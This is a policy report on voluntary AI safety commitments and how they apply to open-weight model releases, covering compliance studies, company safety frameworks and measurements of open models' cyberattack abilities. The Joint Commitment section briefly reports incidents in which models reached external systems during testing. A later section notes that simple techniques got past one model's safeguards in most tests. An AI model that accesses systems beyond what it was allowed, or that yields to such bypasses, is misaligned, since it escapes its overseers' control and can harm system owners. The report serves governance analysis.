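The European Commission created the AI Pact to persuade companies to prepare for the AI Act before its duties applied. The first signatories, announced in September 2024, numbered more than a hundred and included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. They made three basic pledges: to adopt a strategy for governing AI within the company and working towards compliance with the Act, to identify systems likely to count as high-risk under it, and to teach their staff about AI. More than half made further pledges, such as ensuring human oversight and labelling deepfakes.

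A company could keep every one of these pledges and still publish any model. In the Act, "high-risk" mostly refers to uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, so looking for high-risk systems doesn't require a company to consider what other people might do with published weights. The Pact was never meant to govern open release, so it is poor evidence of how well voluntary commitments can do so. The European instruments that deal with published models are the Act itself and its code of practice.

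### The American testing order of 2026

After President Trump rescinded his predecessor's reporting requirements, his administration returned to voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to set up the testing arrangement.

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
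2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building has reached that level.
3. If it has, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure such as power or banking.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no interval between that point and public release.

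The order does not name open-weight models, but nothing in it excludes them. It defines a covered model by what the model can do, so an open model that reached the NSA's level would qualify. This is a better test for open models than the White House and Seoul definitions, because a model stays in scope when a competitor builds a stronger one. The only passage that is clearly about published models limits the government's power. It rules out reading the testing provisions as authority to require a licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

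Early access would be particularly useful before an open release, because defenders could begin repairing flaws before attackers had the model. The developer of a closed model can provide much the same advantage after launch, by admitting customers gradually and blocking suspicious ones, but the developer of an open-weight model can provide it only before publication.

Yet the administration appears to have left open models out. On 4 August, officials met leading companies to discuss the framework the order had called for. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. It would focus on the leading products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Press reports also describe a plan to include open-weight models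 later.

The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), so the details come from people who attended or heard about the meeting. They describe a covered model as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, though one source said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Companies were to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and the government would keep them in high-security settings with detailed records of access. The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

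The exemption matters only when an open model reaches the NSA's level, which is when a review would be most useful. Open models' lower capability, which Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in their report, is a weak argument for the exemption, because models below that level do not need one. A better argument is that many open models come from small developers who could not easily manage a secure month-long review. That would justify helping them or shortening the process, and it applies less well to Meta or Nvidia.

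The exemption may not please even the companies it covers. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. She also pointed out that the exemption covers the models that most worry Washington, the open releases of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American scheme that included open models would not have made these companies take part.

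People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The secrecy also creates a problem for open release, because a developer deciding whether to publish a model cannot look up the level of capability that the government considers dangerous.

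Other parts of the order may do more about open models than the testing scheme does. The order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. These measures act on criminals and vulnerable software, so they apply whether a hacker used a closed model or a downloaded one, and they still work after copies of a model have spread.

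### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document is two pages long, and signatures take up one of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

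The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
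2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

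The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, under which companies tested and reported but nobody independent examined their controls as a whole. The accord is weaker in other respects. Its four layers include no duty to publish the auditors' findings, whereas the 2023 signatories promised public reports. They also lack a threshold above which a company would hold a model back, which the Seoul commitments include.

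Open weights do not appear in the terms that Webindia123 reproduces, or in the longer quotations from the first three layers in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The terms also fit published models badly. The auditor must check that "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company can meet this standard during training and in any service it runs itself. Once it has published the weights, it has no monitoring of other people's copies for an auditor to examine, and it cannot fix problems in those copies. Taken literally, a promise to fix every problem found during deployment would forbid open release. The signatories very probably did not mean that, since they included Meta and Nvidia. They were probably thinking of models on their own computers.

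Recent events support this reading. Mascellino links the words about unintended hacking to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached external systems during testing. Better controls inside a company are a sensible response to such incidents, but they have less to do with a fraudster who downloads a model and deliberately uses it for fraud.

The signatories had also disagreed publicly about open models two months earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed a letter defending open weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. Companies can sign a text about internal controls without settling that disagreement, and the White House commitments of 2023 also left it unsettled.

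Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so has the most obvious route to punishing a broken public promise. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start". Legislation was not imminent, because Trump opposed it and Congress was at an impasse.

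Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. A few days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force could in principle check whether the companies keep their promises, but the accord does not assign that task to any government body.

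### Do promises to test already cover open releases?

There is a good case that the commitments already cover open release. The 2023 commitments require red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", and offering a model for anyone to download is clearly a public release. The Seoul promise applies to deploying a model by any means. On this view, a special clause on open weights would add nothing, and the commitments are right to be neutral about how a company distributes its models.

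The case mostly succeeds for one kind of release, an open model that is also the most powerful its company has made. The September 2023 wording commits the company to test such a model and publish the results. If the model also matches the best in the industry, the Seoul commitments require the company to compare the model's risks with a threshold.

The case is much weaker for a company that publishes a model somewhat less capable than its own best closed one. Suppose the open model is still good enough at finding software flaws to reach the NSA's level. It is outside the September 2023 scope because the company has a stronger model, and arguably outside the Seoul scope because the industry has a stronger one. Executive Order 14409 would cover it, but the August framework reportedly would not. The Joint Commitment applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and its published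 terms do not make clear whether this model counts as one.

An open model sometimes adds little risk when a stronger closed model already exists, but an attacker may still prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors. Since open models usually trail closed ones, a definition of "frontier" based on rank will tend to miss them even as they become more dangerous in absolute terms.

Where a testing promise applies, a company can keep it by testing the model only with its refusals in place. None of the commitments explicitly requires a company to test what the model can do after fine-tuning, and few developers of open models report such a test. The Seoul reference to foreseeable misuse can be read as requiring one, but nothing explicit rules out a narrower reading.

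For open-weight models, testing does little good unless it also affects the decision to publish. Of these instruments, only the Seoul commitments link testing to that decision, and they let each company set its own threshold. General promises to test thus nominally cover some open releases, but they leave out many likely ones and do not require the most informative test.

| Instrument | Signatories | Models covered | Treatment of open release | Checking | Consequence of breach |
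|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven American companies | Models above the "current industry frontier" | Not addressed; protects unreleased weights only | Outside experts join in red-teaming; companies report on themselves | None specified |
| White House commitments, September 2023 | Eight more companies, then Apple in 2024 | Models above the company's own best | Same as July | Same as July | None specified |
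| Bletchley testing arrangements, 2023 | Governments and leading AI companies | New frontier models | Not addressed | Government testing, with the company's agreement | None specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Not addressed by name; the promise not to deploy above a threshold should apply | Companies assess themselves and explain any outside involvement | None specified |
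| EU AI Pact, 2024 | More than 100 companies at launch | AI that a company develops or uses, especially high-risk systems | Not addressed | No independent audit | None; the pledges are not legally binding |
| Executive Order 14409 and August framework, 2026 | Developers who choose to take part | Under the order, models above a classified level of cyber capability; under the framework, reportedly closed models only | Not named in the order; reportedly exempt under the framework | Government testing for up to 30 days | None specified; participation is voluntary |
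| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Frontier models | Absent from the reported terms | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None announced; "morally binding" |

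## Whether signatories have kept their commitments

None of the commitments includes a penalty for breaking it, so compliance depends on the companies and on whoever checks. Outsiders have closely examined two sets, the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments, relying almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on weights, for example, became three indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it did what the indicator describes. Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company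 and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion, and blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

The signatories' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

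Several signatories release model weights, among them Meta, IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI. Their results varied a great deal between commitments.

| Company | All indicators | Red-teaming | Public reporting | Rewards for reporting flaws | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 71% | 50% | 0% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
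| Cohere | 43% | 33% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 33% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| All 16 signatories | 53% | 35% | 64% | 34% | 17% or 23% |

Testing and reporting matter most for open release, because a company can do both before it releases a model. All five companies described their models' capabilities and limitations, a kind of reporting that also helps to promote a model. Only Meta earned the point for publishing safety evaluations, and none of the five showed that its red-teaming covered every danger listed in the commitments.

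Weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, though the paper reports that average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed in the text among 11 companies that scored zero but has full marks in the table of scores. The lower figure fits the rest of the text better, since the authors also write that no company earned full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

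Neither figure is very informative about open release, because the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. The study scored each company on its flagship model. Anyone could download Meta's, so its weights were no longer secret and there was nothing to protect.

### What the scores leave open

The study measures disclosure, which only the commitment on public reporting required. A score of 53% therefore does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because the details could help someone steal them.

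The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made sound and images, but half the signatories made no such models and passed by default. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum to share information because they all belonged to the same US government consortium. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two charities, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. IBM earned a point for reporting on adversarial testing but none for red-teaming, which suggests that small differences between companies' scores do not mean much.

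A more serious difficulty is working out what the promises changed. Companies can score well on many indicators for things they already did or had commercial reasons to do. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their existing business practices. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed. The study has neither. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they did differently because of their promises.

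### Who met the Seoul deadline

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework, a promise that is easy to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies had to release details of their risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several left it until the last moment. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all just produced frameworks. He saw this as a sign that the industry took its commitments seriously.

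*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents that the research organisation METR compiled after the deadline, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

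All of these six except Inflection are known for releasing model weights, so the clearest failures to keep the Seoul commitments are concentrated among the developers that matter most for open release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026. Both had promised not to deploy a model above a certain level of risk, but neither had told the public what that level was.

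To comply, signatories must implement their frameworks as well as publish them. The Index lists Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks as substantially implemented, though Anthropic's rating is based on the company's own answers to a survey. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the Seoul summit.

### Meta's rules for releasing weights

Among the companies that published frameworks, Meta is the most revealing case because it had long released its best models openly. Under its first framework, a model counted as "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this makes the threshold depend on what competitors offer. A dangerous model might not reach the threshold if another company's model could do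 the same thing. Meta published no assessment of its early 2025 models, so outsiders could not see whether it had applied its rules.

A second version was in use by April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is a lower bar, since several models can each contribute substantially. It also deals with open release more directly than the Seoul text does:

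- It treats open release as a separate kind of deployment, and the planned deployment influences which tests Meta runs.
- Meta usually tests a version of the model without safeguards, and considers how people might enhance the model's capabilities.
- Meta will publish a report on each frontier model it releases, whether open or closed, and explain why it considered the release acceptable.
- If Meta later opens a model that it first released as closed, it will promptly update that report.

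These rules suit downloadable models well, but Meta's own executives still make the decision, and either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a deployment. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the framework for giving the board no power over that decision, and judged that Meta had weakened its earlier promise to pause. The second version makes a dangerous open release easier to identify but commits Meta less firmly to a particular response.

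### How independent graders rated the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, which releases model weights, came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already use.

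Two weaknesses are particularly important for open models. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on explaining how changes after training, such as fine-tuning, affect their assessment of what a model can do.

For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover conduct as well as documents.

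| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between grades mean little. The Index also grades companies on how well they protect safeguards from fine-tuning, which is very hard for anyone who publishes weights. Even so, its main criticisms are that there are few thresholds outsiders can measure and little independent oversight, and Stelling and colleagues reached the same criticisms using a different method.

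Meta's overall grade rose from a D in the previous edition of the Index. Some of that improvement may be due to legal requirements rather than public scrutiny, since the Index notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

### Promises that companies weakened

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August xAI had dropped that promise and said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced several precise thresholds with vaguer ones and no longer named the internal councils that would review decisions.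 It also allowed the company to justify deploying a model on the grounds that the model added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed.

The best-known change came from Anthropic, which published the first framework of this kind in 2023. In the third version, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. It committed only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

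Some of these changes may reflect poorly designed promises rather than bad faith, and a company that stops development while others continue may let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, so Anthropic could remove one of the strongest parts of its promise and still follow the procedure.

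Wildeford defends voluntary commitments partly on the grounds that a company that breaks its commitments risks public outrage and government action, if people are paying attention. The penalty for weakening the pause pledges has been mild by comparison. One reviewer for the Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but Anthropic kept its C+ and its top ranking.

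A company that makes its commitments conditional on what competitors do builds the marginal risk argument into its own rules. Once any developer, signatory or not, has published the weights of a dangerous model, every company with such a condition can cite that release indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, however, that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage when others go ahead regardless. Both points are sound, and they suggest that one company's promise is worth less when its rivals make none.

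### When developers held models back

The most convincing evidence that voluntary commitments work would be a case where a company planned to publish a model, found it too dangerous under its own rules, and kept the weights private. Developers have held models back for safety reasons several times, but none of the main cases fits this description exactly.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the earliest well-known example. The company had made no promise to any government, but it withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. That August, two researchers from Brown University published their own replica, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it lost little by waiting,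 but the delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions.

In July 2023, days before it signed the White House commitments, Meta published three sizes of Llama 2 but held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had enough time to red-team it. This is a clear case of a company delaying weights for a safety reason, but the delay had little effect on what attackers could obtain. Meta had already published a larger and more capable version, and about five weeks later it released a 34-billion-parameter programming model built on Llama 2.

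OpenAI's gpt-oss is a stronger example. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI had already announced the model and developers were waiting for it, so the delay was a real sacrifice, even if it lasted only weeks. The company judged the results of its worst-case test against its own safety framework, the kind of document that the Seoul commitments require. This is good evidence that a framework can shape how a company prepares an open release. But because the model stayed below the framework's threshold, the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the model had exceeded it.

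In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for less than $50 each. The company gave up sales to most of its potential customers, which makes it more credible that safety was the motive, although exclusive access can also attract publicity and valuable clients. But Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so it wasn't choosing between open and closed release. When it released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could comply only because the weights were still on its own computers.

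Meta's Muse Spark comes closest to a case of a signatory withholding a model's weights because of its commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had launched the model without open weights, breaking with its earlier practice. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that, before safeguards, the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably reached the "high risk" category. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable after adding several layers of protection to the model's deployment in its assistant, Meta AI. Under Meta's original framework, a "high" rating was a reason not to release a model, so the decision to keep the weights private looks like the kind of restraint that defenders of voluntary commitments hope for.

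The decision also has good commercial explanations. *Life After Llama* links it to Meta's plans for its own products and its wish to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Keeping weights private is also the usual way to make money from a model, so a company may need no safety reason to do it.

Meta's next move fits the commercial explanation better. In August 2026 it released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a way to challenge Chinese open models and prevent a few companies from controlling powerful AI. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* cites the rising cost of running AI models and business customers' desire for more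 control over them.

The change of plan does not by itself violate Meta's framework. Muse Spark 1.2 may be less dangerous in biology than the original, or Meta may remove some of its abilities before publishing it. But Meta judged a later variant of the original, Muse Spark Contemplating, to be safe enough as a chat interface within Meta AI, and people who download weights do not have to use that interface. If Meta keeps its promise to report on every frontier release, it will have to explain why an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 is acceptable without the interface's protections.

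## Developers and distributors outside the commitments

Meta has published promises that outsiders can hold it to, but most developers of the strongest open-weight models have made no such promises to anyone outside China. Neither have most of the people who adapt and distribute those models.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

In early November 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. When the model was still available only as a service, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth overall on its general index, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It scored higher than the best models from two Chinese rivals, Xiaomi and DeepSeek.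 Another ranking, based on more than 17,500 long tasks set by real users, placed it first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, more than any other country's, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). By March, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Xinhua and People's Daily are state media with a reason to promote these successes, but the figures on downloads and variants come from Hugging Face, an American company.

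The table shows which of the main open-weight developers signed the three best-known sets of commitments.

| Developer | Open-weight models | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3 | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4-Pro | No | No | No |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen family | No | No | No |
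| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | No | No | No |
| Mistral AI (France) | Mistral family | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron family | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The American companies signed all the commitments, but none of them makes the most capable open-weight model. Of the five Chinese developers, only Z.ai signed any, and it missed its Seoul deadline. The group outside the commitments is also larger than the table shows. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems.

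### How far open models trail closed ones

These absences matter more the closer open models come to the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For a given open model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

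It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest needed some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed the skills of someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

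The other kind of test was an attack on a simulated computer network. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse.

AISI therefore estimated that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range reflects the difference between GLM-5.2's results on short tasks and on long attacks, not a margin of error. AISI is less confident in the long-attack result because it used fewer networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance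 out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open models were also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5.

Other measurements are broadly consistent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February 2026. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) advise caution about that comparison because some models' scores come from only a few tests.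 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models have trailed closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026.

Open models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind closed ones. In July, AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that spring. By December, one open model had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched a leading closed model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held while the ability available to anyone who downloads a model had risen.

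### What Chinese developers have promised and done

Chinese companies have made safety promises at home as well as at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about their safety work. These promises resemble the White House commitments and have a similar weakness, in that they set no level of danger at which a company would keep a model's weights private.

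China's international declarations support open release more than they caution against it. China was one of the 64 signatories to the February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration endorses open-source AI for the public without addressing the most advanced models separately.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026. British and American government testers then examined it, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The testers found the model well behind the best American ones. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a set of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. But it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop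 it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as planned.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, withholding the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. In October, Moonshot described how it had measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusually frank for a product launch.

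These steps show that a company can restrain itself without a Western commitment, but they also suggest that the restraint was modest. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the government testers had similar results with earlier Chinese models. Even after Moonshot's reduction, Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than any other open-weight model AISI had tested, although it might have been more dangerous without the reduction. None of these companies promised to repeat these steps, so they would break no commitment by releasing their next models without them.

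### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023. Özcan and colleagues point out that the measures apply to open and closed models alike, but focus more on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and safeguarding users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

The measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it and correct the model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba run public services in China, so they have these duties. But the duties come from running the service, not from publishing weights, and a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public falls outside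 the measures. An order to correct a model also has no effect on copies that people in other countries have downloaded.

A safety framework backed by the Chinese government, revised in September 2025, warns that open release can spread a model's defects and help criminals build malicious models, but the framework is non-binding guidance.

The Chinese government could still restrict open release for other reasons, and Özcan and colleagues mention that it might do so to protect strategic national interests. Such a decision would probably do more to keep Chinese weights private than any promise made at a Western summit. But its aim would be to keep an advantage, and the threshold for restricting a model might have little to do with the danger it poses to the rest of the world.

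### Uneven standards among developers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues, July 2025) compares how developers handled similar risks. The comparison is short and narrative, unlike the scored studies of the White House and Seoul signatories. Its main example contrasts Anthropic with DeepSeek. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That same month DeepSeek released an update to its open-weight model R1 with minimal constraints. By July the updated R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on combined measures of general capability.

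The contrast between R1 and Opus 4 is less damning than it looks. As the paper acknowledges, general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less useful for that purpose than Opus 4. Anthropic also still sold access to Opus 4, with added safeguards. But the example shows that two companies with models of similar general ability could take very different precautions, and that no shared test existed to determine which company was right.

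The paper found uneven practice in Europe too. Mistral, which had signed at Seoul, offered only a system for moderating users' inputs, with no further testing of what its models could do. Whether a developer had signed therefore did not show how careful it was. In 2026 Moonshot, which had signed no commitments, published more about limiting one dangerous ability than some signatories have published about their thresholds.

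### Makers of derivative models and small developers

The developers of leading models are few enough to meet as a group, but the people who alter those models are too numerous to do so. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, and that GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

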